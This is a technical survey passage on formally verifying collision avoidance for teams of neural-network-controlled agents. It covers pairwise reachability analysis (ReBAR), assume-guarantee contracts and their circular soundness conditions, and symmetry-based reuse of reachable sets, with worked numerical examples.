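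A ReLU network is a continuous function, so nearby starting states lead to nearby next states, and a connected starting set stays connected. If some of its states pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the reachable set has to bend round the obstacle like a horseshoe. A convex enclosure of that shape can overlap the obstacle even when the set itself does not. Splitting the starting set helps once each piece is small enough for its convex enclosure to miss the obstacle. With two moving agents, it may be necessary to split the set along the variables of both.

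A backward analysis avoids the horseshoe by computing which states lead to a collision. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* notes that a forward set applies to one particular set of starting states, whereas a backward set shows in general which states are safe.

For a single agent, one can compute two kinds of backward set. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the *backreachable set* as all states from which some permitted command leads to the unsafe set. The *backprojection set* is smaller because it contains only the states from which the given policy's command leads there. They computed the larger set first because linear bounds on a network must be defined over a region. Splitting both the unsafe set and the backreachable set reduced the error almost tenfold for the same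 computing time.

The obstacles in these backprojection analyses are stationary. A collision with another agent can happen anywhere, so almost any position of the first agent can lead to a collision, depending on where the second agent is. In ordinary coordinates, the backprojection set would cover the whole space and give no information.

ReBAR describes a collision by the *relative position* p, which is the second agent's position minus the first agent's. In its main experiment, two agents with a radius of 0.5 collide if both coordinates of p are between −1 and 1, so the collision set is a square around the origin, wherever the agents are. The *relative backprojection set* contains every relative position from which the two policies can bring p into the square at the next step.

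That set can have dents, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each edge, with a direction a chosen in advance, it solves a mixed-integer program:

minimise a · p, subject to

- the current joint state lies in the analysed domain;
- the agents move for one step under their networks' commands;
- the relative position after the step lies in the collision set.

If the minimum is b, every dangerous relative position satisfies a · p ≥ b. Repeating the minimization for every edge gives the tightest polygon with those edge directions, apart from rounding. The program also allows for sensor error by letting each network's input differ from the true state by a set amount.

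If the polygon lies entirely inside the collision square, the pair is safe for all time. Agents that are not colliding are outside the square and therefore outside the polygon, so they do not collide at the next step or, by induction, at any later step.

The proof assumes at every step that the joint state is still in the analysed domain, but does not show it. Further programs of the same kind could check this by finding the largest and smallest values of each variable after one step from anywhere in the domain. If these values all lie within the domain, the agents can never leave it. Dong and colleagues do not report such a check.

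The polygon is also hard to keep inside the square when agents cannot stop immediately. In a second model, the networks command accelerations of up to 2 units in each direction. Two agents that are 1.5 units apart along one axis and closing at 3 units per step will be 0.5 units apart at the next step, even if both brake as hard as they can. If the domain includes such speeds, the polygon must extend outside the square, so no policy can pass the test.

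ReBAR can then cover earlier time steps by treating the polygon as a new collision set and repeating the calculation. Agents that start outside all the polygons are guaranteed not to collide for a fixed number of steps. Each repetition keeps only the relative position, so it may combine a position with a velocity that the agents could not have there. The method of Rober and colleagues loses less information because it requires one consistent chain of states and commands to the unsafe set.

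Like other discrete-time proofs, the induction does not cover what happens between steps. In the main experiment, each agent can move by up to 1 unit per step in each direction. The pair can therefore move from relative position (−1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1) in one step. Both positions are outside the square, but halfway between them the agents' centres are 0.78 units apart, so two agents with a radius of 0.5 would overlap.

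### What ReBAR proved

Dong and colleagues proved only the pair with one stationary agent safe for all time, subject to the assumption about the domain. Their main experiment used two moving agents whose networks imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a standard rule in which each agent takes half the responsibility for avoiding the other. The networks learned from a million examples and reproduced the rule closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001.

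ReBAR analysed this pair in 11.2 seconds and did not find it safe everywhere. The polygon extends beyond the collision square, particularly where the second agent is below and to the right of the first. This makes sense because the second agent's goal is above and to the left of the first agent's, so the two have to cross from there. A small average imitation error is evidently a poor guide to worst-case behaviour.

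Dong and colleagues also simulated two million cases, and the polygon contained every dangerous position that the simulations found. They count the other positions in the polygon as dangers that sampling missed, but some may be safe positions included only because the polygon is convex.

A pair that fails the general proof can still be safe in many places, and the polygon can then be used as a quick test during operation. A small linear program checks whether any position consistent with the current measurements lies in the polygon. If none does, the pair cannot collide at the next step. The test took 1.4 milliseconds because it no longer involves the networks. In one example, the first agent was known to be in a region 2 units wide and 1 unit high, and the second in a region 1.5 units wide and 1 unit high. The test correctly flagged a possible collision.

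### From one pair to a team

ReBAR-MA applies the same analysis to every pair. This analysis covers the case raised in the first section, where a drone swerves into a second one while avoiding a third. Each network takes the joint state of the whole team as input, and the program for a pair includes every joint state in the domain, so it accounts for any swerve the third drone might cause. A proof for one pair therefore holds whatever the other drones do within the domain, and does not depend on the other pairs passing.

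The drawback is that the program also allows arrangements that cannot occur, such as a third drone in the same place as the first. When ReBAR-MA computes backward over several steps, the third drone may even jump to a new place between them. Excluding arrangements in which another pair has already collided would give tighter results and amount to an assume-guarantee argument, but it would require more yes-or-no variables. Reach-SDP-MA's boxes can likewise be read as guarantees about where each neighbour will be at the next step.

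Dong and colleagues tested teams of 2 to 10 agents, each with a network of two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The analysis took between 202 and 322 seconds per pair. It took longest with 10 agents, although each program still contained only two networks. This is probably because those networks take the states of more agents as input.

These agents had not been trained to avoid each other and would probably fail verification as a team, so the experiment measures only running time. Ten agents form 45 pairs. Analysing the pairs one after another, at about 322 seconds each, takes 14,476 seconds, or about 4 hours. With enough computers to analyse all the pairs at once, the time falls to about 5 minutes. For 24 drones, which form 276 pairs, analysis in sequence would take about 25 hours if the time per pair did not rise any further. Identical agents could reduce this by making many pairs equivalent,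 but here each agent has its own network and goal.

### Where the two approaches stand in 2026

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend either method directly to teams with nonlinear physics and local observations. Dong and colleagues listed both extensions as future work. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives a general reason for slow progress. A requirement such as avoiding collisions concerns several agents at once, so techniques that split many single-agent problems do not generally carry over to teams.

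Most of the methods needed for nonlinear physics exist for single agents. The FABRIC strategy of Akinwande and colleagues could in principle treat two agents as one nonlinear system with collisions as its unsafe set, but computation time is an obstacle. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), forward analysis dominates because existing backward methods scale poorly. A pair has twice as many variables as a single agent, and FABRIC already needed up to three hours for one rigid body.

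Network size also limits verification. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes reachability analysis as practical for controllers with hundreds of neurons, and direct verification of planners with millions of neurons as intractable. It instead lets the large planner propose a path and verifies only a small network that keeps the robot close to that path. FABRIC's 1,000-neuron controller is somewhat above the practical range. In the 10-agent test, the two networks in each pair had 80 hidden neurons in total.

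Splitting by agent has gone further for certificates than for reachable sets. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) verifies vehicles and drones one node at a time and reuses the result for equivalent nodes. When a new group joins a trained team, only the new part needs training.

Both ideas, a forward set for each agent and a check for each pair, have also been tested on real drones, though without analyzing a neural network. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, equipped eight quadrotors with small onboard computers. Each drone repeatedly computes a box that should contain its motion over the next 4 seconds and broadcasts it by radio. The others check whether the box overlaps their own, and an overlap triggers avoidance. One round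 takes about half a second, and the broadcast takes up 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of that. The drones avoided all collisions in six outdoor flights of the full swarm.

Checking only the current situation is far easier than checking every possible start, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The box comes from a simple model that projects the drone's current motion forwards. If the policy turns the drone sharply within the 4 seconds, the drone may leave its box. The method can also raise false alarms. One box covers the whole period, so two drones that cross the same point at different times have overlapping boxes even though they never meet. More computing time makes the boxes tighter. In one example, a warning produced with a computing limit of 0.001 seconds disappeared when the limit was 0.05 seconds.

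Verification with local observations remains the least developed area. ReBAR's networks read the state of the whole team. Reach-SDP-MA uses a fixed list of neighbours, which does not suit drones like those in *LEARN*, whose two closest neighbours change during flight. To encode the choice of neighbours, a mixed-integer program needs extra yes-or-no variables for which drone is closer. It also has to approximate the comparison, because the straight-line distance between two drones is not a linear function of their positions. When one neighbour replaces another, the network's input jumps, so two almost identical joint states can lead to quite different commands. Marzari and colleagues point to a further difficulty with policies that have memory. Each agent acts on its own history of partial observations, so a verifier has to work out which combinations of histories can occur together.

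## When can each agent be verified alone under promises about the others?

A contract lets a verifier check one agent using promises about its neighbours' behaviour instead of their networks. One such promise might be that the car ahead will stay within half a metre of its planned position. If an engineer later retrains that car's network, the verifier only has to recheck that car's promise, whereas a joint analysis would have to be redone from the start.

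### Contracts and how they combine

Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair (A, G). The *assumption* A describes the inputs a component may expect, and the *guarantee* G describes the outputs it must then deliver. A component *satisfies* the contract if A implies G in every behaviour of the component. For a car in a convoy, A might be that the car ahead never brakes harder than 5 m/s², and G that the gap never falls below 2 metres. If the car ahead does brake harder, the contract does not restrict the follower.

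One contract *refines* another if it can replace it. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) defines this as assuming no more and guaranteeing at least as much. A contract to keep a 3-metre gap even when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² refines the one above. Every system that satisfies the refining contract also satisfies the original. An engineer can therefore break a requirement on the convoy into contracts for the cars, and each car's contract into contracts for its parts.

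*Composition* combines the contracts of connected components into one contract for the whole. The environment then has to satisfy only the assumptions that the components do not satisfy for each other. The *quotient* works in reverse, deriving the contract of a missing component. Narter and colleagues use emergency braking as an example. With an obstacle d metres away, the vehicle's speed over the next second must be at most d − 1 metres per second, so that at least a metre remains. The vehicle follows its commanded speed to within 0.5 m/s, so a supervisor that never commands more than d − 1.5 m/s meets this requirement. If the supervisor is a neural network, a network verifier has to check that its commands never exceed this limit. Pacti, an open-source tool for contracts, can now compute such results for requirements that extend over time.

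### When circular promises are valid

The simplest rule for combining contracts is non-circular. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe it in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*: one first proves that a component has a property under an assumption, then proves that the rest of the system always meets that assumption. This suits a platoon in which each vehicle reads only the one ahead, because the proof can start with the leader and work backwards. Drones that avoid each other have no leader, so each drone's promise depends on another's and the reasoning becomes circular.

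Promises that depend on each other can be worthless. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and each promises to stay in its lane for as long as the other does. If both swerve at the same moment, neither breaks its promise, because each had to stay in its lane only while the other did.

This circular reasoning is sound if each promise covers one more step than its assumption: "if the other car has kept its lane up to step t, I will keep mine up to step t + 1". If either car ever left its lane, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both cars would have kept their lanes until then, so both promises would have applied and ruled out the departure. Therefore, neither car can leave its lane.

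Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, prove this for networks of systems in discrete time. The argument needs three conditions:

- every agent starts inside its promised set;
- if an agent and its neighbours are inside their promised sets now, the agent is inside its own at the next step, whatever the allowed disturbance;
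- each neighbour's promise is at least as strong as what the agent assumes about it.

Digital policies usually provide the one-step delay automatically, because the network reads the neighbours' states at one step and its command changes the agent's own state by the next. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds run-time shields on circular contracts, in which each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations.

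In continuous time there is no next step, and physically coupled agents affect each other at once. Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore distinguish two ways of keeping a contract:

- *Weak satisfaction*: if the assumption holds up to time t, the guarantee holds up to time t.
- *Uniform strong satisfaction*: there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, whenever the assumption holds up to time t, the guarantee holds up to time t + δ.

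Weak satisfaction is provably enough if the physical influences between groups of agents form no loop. If there are loops, the agents need uniform strong satisfaction and must start inside their guaranteed sets.

Weak promises can fail when agents depend on each other in a loop. Suppose two agents have states x₁ and x₂ that start at zero, and each agent promises to keep its state there. Let x₁ change at the rate √|x₂| and x₂ at the rate √|x₁|. Each state stays at zero as long as the other does, so both agents weakly satisfy their contracts. But x₁ = x₂ = t²/4 also solves the two equations, so both states can leave zero together. This is possible because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) likewise points to a counterexample whose dynamics are not locally Lipschitz, meaning that their steepness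 is unbounded near some point. ReLU networks have bounded steepness, so a ReLU policy cannot cause this failure by itself.

The δ must be the same at all times because the guaranteed sets of Liu and colleagues exclude their boundaries. If δ could shrink, extensions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on would never get past one second, and the state might be on the boundary at that moment. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022), an earlier version of this work, uses a fixed δ to extend the proof one interval at a time.

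A safety margin turns weak satisfaction into strong satisfaction. Suppose a drone weakly satisfies its contract even when its neighbours stray 10 centimetres outside their promised sets. Neighbours that fly at no more than 2 metres per second need at least 0.05 seconds to stray that far, so the drone's guarantee lasts at least 0.05 seconds longer than the assumption. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) similarly derives strong satisfaction from robust safety, provided that the safe set includes its boundary and the dynamics are locally Lipschitz. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) extends both notions to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, where weak satisfaction is also generally not enough when components depend on each other in a loop.

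Liu and colleagues apply their theory to a ring of 1,000 heated rooms, each exchanging heat with its two neighbours. The guarantee comes from a control formula designed to satisfy the contracts, so it does not apply to a trained network. The formula also requires at least as many control inputs as state variables, which rules out a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four rotors.

### A safe pair that box contracts cannot verify

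Consider two agents that influence each other equally:

next xᵢ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.3xⱼ + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1

Each of the two agents promises to keep its state within r of zero, assuming the other does the same. In the worst case, the next state is 0.5r + 0.3r + 0.1 from zero. The promise therefore holds if 0.8r + 0.1 ≤ r, that is, if r ≥ 0.5. Each agent can be verified alone, and the result holds for all time.

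Now change the couplings to +0.6 and −0.6:

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂ + d₁ and next x₂ = 0.5x₂ − 0.6x₁ + d₂

The worst case is now 1.1r + 0.1, which is larger than r for every r. Using different radii for the two agents does not help, since r₁ would have to be at least 1.2r₂ + 0.2 and r₂ at least 1.2r₁ + 0.2, which cannot both hold. Intervals not centred on zero also fail, because their widths must satisfy inequalities of the same form.

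Yet the joint system is stable, because its eigenvalues, 0.5 ± 0.6i, have modulus 0.78. Without disturbances, each step turns the joint state by about 50 degrees and brings it 22% closer to the origin. The disturbances push it out by at most 0.14 per step. A joint state that starts within 0.65 of the origin therefore stays within 0.65 forever, and so does each agent's state, though no pair of interval contracts can prove this.

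Like separate boxes, the contracts don't capture how the two agents' states are related. From x₁ = x₂ = r, the first agent moves to 1.1r while the second falls to −0.1r. If both couplings were +0.6, both agents would move to 1.1r together and the joint system really would be unstable. A check that uses only the size of each coupling gives the same result for both systems, so it has to reject both.

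Following both agents for two steps before drawing a new box would solve the problem. The worst case after two steps is 0.71r + 0.21, so any r of at least 0.73 works at every second step. But this requires a joint model of the two agents, which the contracts were meant to avoid.

A contract for a limited horizon can instead set a different radius for each step. If both agents start within 0.1 of zero, they can promise to be within 0.77 of zero after five steps and within 6.4 after twenty. The five-step bound is useful, but the twenty-step bound is almost ten times the true limit.

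### How to find contracts

The examples above had one unknown radius, but in a real team each agent's promise may involve many numbers. A tighter promise from one agent also depends on tighter promises from its neighbours.

A *small-gain condition* is a quick check for simple loops. In the first example, if agent j stays within rⱼ, agent i can stay within 0.6rⱼ + 0.2, where the factor 0.6 is the *gain*. Consistent promises exist if the product of the gains around the loop is below 1, and here it is 0.36. In the second example, each gain is 1.2 and the product is 1.44, so the condition fails.

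Chen and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear gains and more than two agents. For each agent, they sample bounds on its neighbours and compute the bound the agent can keep under each. A central optimisation then searches for one set of bounds that every agent can keep if the others do. Once it finds a valid contract, repeating the calculation can tighten it. In the first example, agents that start within 1 of zero are within 0.9 after one step and 0.82 after two, and the bound approaches 0.5.

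One test of the method used a model of a power grid with three generators and six load points. The contracts bounded the phase angle at each point, and a supervising controller corrected any command that would have violated them. In simulation, the frequency deviation never exceeded its limit. Without the supervisor, the phase angles were not guaranteed to stay within their bounds.

For linear systems, the search can be much faster. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) describes each promise as a zonotope whose vectors can be scaled, and treats the neighbours' influence as an extra disturbance. The contracts are correct if the disturbance each subsystem assumes covers the one its neighbours can cause. A score measures how far the contracts are from meeting this condition. The score is convex in the scaling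 factors, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Each subsystem solves a small linear program, and the solutions show in which direction to adjust the factors.

| State variables | Coupling strength | One large program (s) | One program per subsystem (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 192 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 961 | 3.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | 26.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | 217.27 |

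The largest case has 10,000 subsystems, but its coupling is 10,000 times weaker than in the case with 100 variables. Ghasemi and colleagues reduced the coupling as the network grew because the combined influence of many neighbours could otherwise leave no valid contract. The times also exclude setting up the programs. The experiment shows that the computation scales, but not that contracts exist for large, strongly coupled teams. The method also designs the controllers together with the contracts, so it can choose controllers that fit, whereas a verifier of trained networks has to work with the controllers it is given.

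Linear programs can also check existing contracts. Sharf and colleagues combine linear programs with induction over time for linear systems whose assumptions and guarantees are linear inequalities, and prove that two automated vehicles meet a safety requirement. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) checks whether the components' contracts together imply the contract for the whole system.

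*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) handles nonlinear systems over a finite horizon. It repeatedly refines contracts between subsystems, guided by a measure of how much disturbance each subsystem can tolerate. The resulting contracts are maximal for two subsystems. The method also extends to more subsystems, and its examples include a network of five and a nonlinear microgrid.

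Software can also learn assumptions by proposing one, checking whether the proof succeeds, and using any counterexample to improve the next proposal. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, this method was first applied to components described as finite-state automata and later to probabilistic and hybrid systems.

### Checking a neural policy's side of a contract

A verifier checks a neural agent by letting the network's inputs range over the promised sets and bounding the agent's next state. If the policy reads a neighbour's position, that position is another input that can lie anywhere in the neighbour's promised set. The agent keeps its promise if the bound lies inside its own promised set.

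The two-neuron network from the section on single controllers shows how much the choice of verifier matters. Add a neighbour and a disturbance to that system:

next xᵢ = xᵢ − 0.5 · (ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ)) + 0.3xⱼ + d

The terms in xᵢ again come to 0.5xᵢ, so this is the first example in another form, and the true answer is that any r of at least 0.5 works. The methods described earlier give different answers:

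| Method | Largest distance of the next state from zero | Smallest valid r |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.8r + 0.1 | none |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 1.05r + 0.1 | none |
| Polynomial zonotopes | 0.925r + 0.1 | 1.33 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.8r + 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.8r + 0.1 | 0.5 |

The check covers a single step, so errors do not accumulate, and a contract that passes holds for all time. But the neighbour's influence reduces the margin, so linear bounds with α = 0.5, which showed that the single agent's states shrink, cannot verify the same agent with a neighbour.

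Păsăreanu and colleagues produced contracts for networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes as input the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and recommends one of five actions, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. They ran a network on about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers and grouped nearby inputs that shared an answer. They then used the verifier Reluplex to check whether the network gives the same answer throughout the region around each group.

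In 125 of the 177 verified regions, the network always gives the correct advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain wrong answers. Each region is the assumption of a contract, and the network's behaviour inside it is the guarantee.

They also sketch how to use such a contract in a larger proof. In their example, a car must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light turns red. One contract requires the brakes to stop the car in time once the camera network outputs red. The other requires the network to output red for images close to known examples. Together, the contracts imply the requirement, but only for images in the verified regions. For other images, the car needs a run-time monitor that triggers a safe response.

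In both cases the contracts connect a network to the rest of one vehicle. The other aircraft in ACAS Xu is only a set of inputs and has no contract of its own. No work published up to late 2026 appears to have used explicit contracts between neural-controlled agents to prove a team of them safe. The closest results are the boxes of Reach-SDP-MA, which amount to promises over a limited horizon, and the neural certificates mentioned earlier. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) verifies several neural agents in a closed loop, but treats them as one system.

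One likely reason for the gap is that, in the successful applications of contracts, the controllers are chosen or corrected to fit the contracts. When a network is trained only to do its task well, nothing in the training pushes it to keep its agent inside a convenient box, especially when the neighbouring agents are at the worst corners of their own boxes.

### Contracts as training targets

Training against a contract would address this. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) expresses contracts as regular languages, which describe permitted sequences of events, and translates them automatically into rewards. Each component learns in isolation, under assumptions about its neighbours. Its training problem is a Markov game, a decision problem over time with more than one player. The probabilities that the components meet their contracts together give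 a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) presents AGC-MAS, a framework for teams whose members have different abilities. In the main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze, each moving as it does in chess. They press coloured plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne. An automaton, a diagram of states linked by events, records which plates the team has pressed and which it must press next.

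The framework splits this automaton into one small three-state automaton per event. An event is *armed* if the team may need it later, *active* if the team can carry it out now, and *resolved* if the team can no longer need it. Klukas and Neary prove that these small automata, run together, reproduce the original exactly. The second press of the yellow plate counts as a separate event from the first, so a different piece can do it.

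A contract specifies one or more events, their automaton, a timeout for each event, a required success probability and a rule for choosing the next event. To satisfy it, an agent must complete each event before its timeout with at least the required probability, even from the worst state in which the event can begin. If two components satisfy contracts for different events and their assignments are compatible, their combination satisfies the combined contract.

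This composition rule is simple because the agents hardly interact. The team attempts one event at a time, and agents with no part in it follow an *idle policy*, which must not affect the surroundings or the active agents' motion. This assumption lets the framework avoid the circular promises that collision avoidance requires. In the maze, idle pieces stand still and several pieces can share a square, so idle pieces don't block active ones. A hovering drone would break the assumption because it takes up space and pushes air down onto any drone below it.

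The training algorithm, IHA-MARL, alternates between assigning events to agents, training the agents and measuring their success. After about 0.94 million training steps in the maze, the king succeeded 1% of the time at the first yellow plate and 55% at reaching the throne. The algorithm switched to another route and later gave two of that route's plates to the knight. By 2.75 million steps, each of the six events on the chosen route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%. If these estimates were the true worst-case probabilities, multiplying them would give the team about a 96% chance of success. The evidence for the complete team is one recorded run.

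Klukas and Neary also tested three smaller tasks with two or three agents, training each five times. All teams succeeded in every final test. The comparison methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train, but this does not show how much the contracts helped. Those methods trained neural networks, while IHA-MARL learned a table of action values for its contract-based policies.

The proofs cover splitting the automaton and combining the contracts, but not whether each trained agent satisfies its own contract. In the experiments, the algorithm estimates this by counting successes in 128 test episodes with randomly chosen starting states, and Klukas and Neary state that the results are "not certified". A policy that always failed from 1% of the possible starts would have a worst-case success probability of zero, but 128 random episodes would miss all of those starts 28% of the time.

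They mention Hoeffding's inequality as a way to account for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the inequality would establish an average success rate of only about 89% even from 128 successes in 128 trials, while the contracts in the maze required 97 to 100%. For policies stored as tables on such small grids, one could instead calculate the exact success probability from every starting state. A neural policy with continuous states would need a reachability analysis that also handles probabilities.

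## What work does symmetry save when agents share one policy?

The methods described so far treat each agent, pair or contract as a separate problem. When all agents run the same network, many of these problems differ only in where the agents are, which way they face or how they are numbered. A verifier can then solve one problem and convert the result for the others.

### Moving the scene and exchanging agents

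A function is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly. For example, if a drone's policy is to fly directly away from its nearest neighbour, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees also rotates the command by 90 degrees, so the policy is equivariant under rotation. A policy of always escaping to the east is not equivariant under rotation, because its command stays the same when the scene rotates.

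To reuse reachable sets, a verifier needs both the physics and the policy to be equivariant. Let f(x, u) be the next state after command u, π the policy, γ a transformation of the states and ψ the matching transformation of the commands. The two conditions are

f(γ(x), ψ(u)) = γ(f(x, u)) and π(γ(x)) = ψ(π(x))

Together they imply that one step from a transformed state leads to the transformed next state. The same holds for any number of steps, so transforming the starting set transforms the reachable set in the same way. Transforming an over-approximation of the original reachable set also gives a valid over-approximation of the new one. The set of allowed disturbances must have the same symmetry. If the wind can only blow from the west, results for a drone flying north do not carry over to one flying east.

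Physics limits which transformations are symmetries. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, point out that gravity breaks a quadrotor's symmetry under general rotations. Moving the whole scene in any direction, or turning it about the vertical axis, still leaves the dynamics unchanged.

The other kind of symmetry exchanges identical agents. Swapping two drones in the joint state should swap their next states and change nothing else. This requires all drones to have the same physics and the same network, and the network's output must not depend on the order in which it receives data from a drone's neighbours. Graph neural networks meet this ordering requirement because they combine the neighbours' data with operations such as sums.

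Swapping agents reduces the number of verification problems, and moving and rotating the scene reduces the number of variables in each. If two drones' positions matter only relative to each other, their joint state shrinks from 12 variables to 9. Rotating the scene so that the second drone is always north of the first leaves 8. A grid with ten intervals per variable then has 10⁸ cells instead of 10¹².

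### One reachable set for many flights

*Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) presents CacheReach, a prototype tool that stores and reuses reachable sets. Its main example is a fixed-wing aircraft with four state variables (speed, heading and two position coordinates) that flies from waypoint to waypoint. A hand-written formula steers the aircraft, so the experiments involve no neural networks.

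For each leg of a flight, CacheReach works as follows:

1. It moves the origin to the destination and turns the axes so that the leg lies along the y-axis. In this common frame, every leg becomes a flight to the origin.
2. It draws a box around the transformed starting set and finds all grid cells that the box touches.
3. For each cell, it looks for a stored *reachtube*, a sequence of sets that together cover all motion from that cell. If there is none, it computes one and stores it. If the stored tube covers too short a time, it computes the rest.
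4. It combines the tubes and transforms them back to the original coordinates.
5. It checks the result against fixed obstacles. The states in which the aircraft may switch to the next waypoint form the starting set for the next leg.

Each set in a reachtube covers a short interval of time, so the check also covers the time between steps. Transforming a tube takes little computation, only one matrix multiplication per set for polytopes, whereas computing a tube requires simulations or Taylor expansions.

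Sibai and colleagues tested one to three aircraft on random crossing paths. They also tested one to three agents with a simpler linear model on copies of an S-shaped path.

| Model | Agents | Tubes needed | Share from cache | Time without cache (min) | Time with cache (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 656 | 3% | 3.71 | 3.42 |
| Aircraft | 2 | 1,468 | 20% | 10.78 | 8.20 |
| Aircraft | 3 | 2,052 | 24% | 15.47 | 10.59 |
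| Linear | 1 | 99 | 42% | 0.062 | 0.093 |
| Linear | 2 | 255 | 65% | 0.355 | 0.163 |
| Linear | 3 | 354 | 75% | 0.520 | 0.187 |

The savings depend on how often similar situations recur. The cache supplied all 99 of the extra tubes needed for a third linear agent, but only 37% of the 584 needed for a third aircraft. With three agents, the cache made the analysis 2.8 times faster for the linear model and 1.5 times faster for the aircraft, but it slowed the analysis of a single linear agent.

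These times come from DryVR, which estimates from simulations how quickly trajectories spread, so its tubes are guaranteed only statistically, not strictly proven. With Flow\*, which uses Taylor models, the time for three linear agents fell from 1.5 to 0.68 minutes. In each comparison, both versions needed the same number of tubes. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of reuse, but does not test whether a grid of many small tubes is better than one large tube per leg.

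The aircraft also do not react to each other. CacheReach computes each aircraft's reachable tube separately, then checks whether any two tubes overlap at the same time. The reported times exclude this check, which is the part that grows with the number of pairs.

Reusing checks can extend a proof to unlimited time. Sibai and colleagues describe an aircraft on an endless S-shaped path, with an obstacle in the same place relative to every leg. The aircraft switches legs only when close to the waypoint, within 30 degrees of the leg's direction and near its intended speed, so every new leg starts from a known set. They conclude that checking one leg is enough. Strictly, left and right turns need separate checks because no rotation maps one onto the other, but the number of checks is still finite.

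### What a shared policy adds

Parameter sharing allows similar savings for agents that do react to each other. ReBAR-MA, the pairwise method described earlier, analyses 45 pairs for a team of ten. If all ten agents have the same physics and network, and renumbering them leaves the analysed domain unchanged, then the problem for agents 4 and 7 is the same as the problem for agents 1 and 2. One result then covers all 45 pairs, which would cut the running time on one computer from about 4 hours to 5 minutes. Swapping the two agents in a pair also reverses their relative position, so opposite edges of the danger polygon give the same result and only half of the edges need analysing.

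If the policy takes only relative states as input, the verifier can also place the first agent at the origin, and the single query then covers pairs anywhere in space. The query still contains the states of all ten agents.

Common design choices break these symmetries. For example, agents with individual goals behave differently even if they share a network. A designer can restore the symmetry by making each agent's relative goal an input to the network. One query then covers all goals, but it has more variables and must succeed for the worst combination of goals.

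Agent identifiers cause the same problem. Designers sometimes give a shared network the agent's number as an extra input so that agents can take on different roles. The network may then act differently for each number, so ten agents again form 45 different pairs.

With obstacles or absolute coordinates, agents can still be swapped, but a result proved in one place need not hold in another. A policy that reads its position on a map may avoid a neighbour correctly in one corner of a hall and fail in another. The verifier can still use the cache near a fixed building if it transforms the building together with the aircraft, but the result then applies only where a building stands in the same relative position.

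A network can also be only approximately equivariant, for instance because it learned the symmetry from rotated training examples. Suppose that one step from a turned state ends up to ε away from the turned next state, and that each step magnifies existing differences by at most a factor L. After T steps, the reused set may be off by

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 centimetre and L = 1.1, this is 6 centimetres after five steps and 57 centimetres after twenty. A verifier has to enlarge the reused set by this amount. It also needs a bound on ε proven for all states, not an average measured on test data.

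Exact equivariance is easy to build into a policy. Bousias and colleagues transform a drone's observations into the drone's own frame, apply an ordinary network, and transform the output back. The resulting policy is equivariant for any network weights.

### Symmetry in barrier functions

Bousias and colleagues use this construction for policies and for barrier functions, whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. Their barrier function is *invariant*, meaning its value stays the same when the scene moves or turns. They prove that if the barrier condition holds in one situation, it also holds in every moved or turned copy of that situation. A verifier would therefore need to check only one situation from each equivalent group.

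They also argue that restricting the search to symmetric functions loses nothing if the physics, the safe set and the objective are symmetric. The best safe policy is then equivariant, and averaging any valid barrier function over all transformations makes it invariant. This averaging works for rotations but not directly for translations in unbounded space, over which no uniform average exists. A function of relative positions doesn't need to be averaged over translations because it is already invariant to them.

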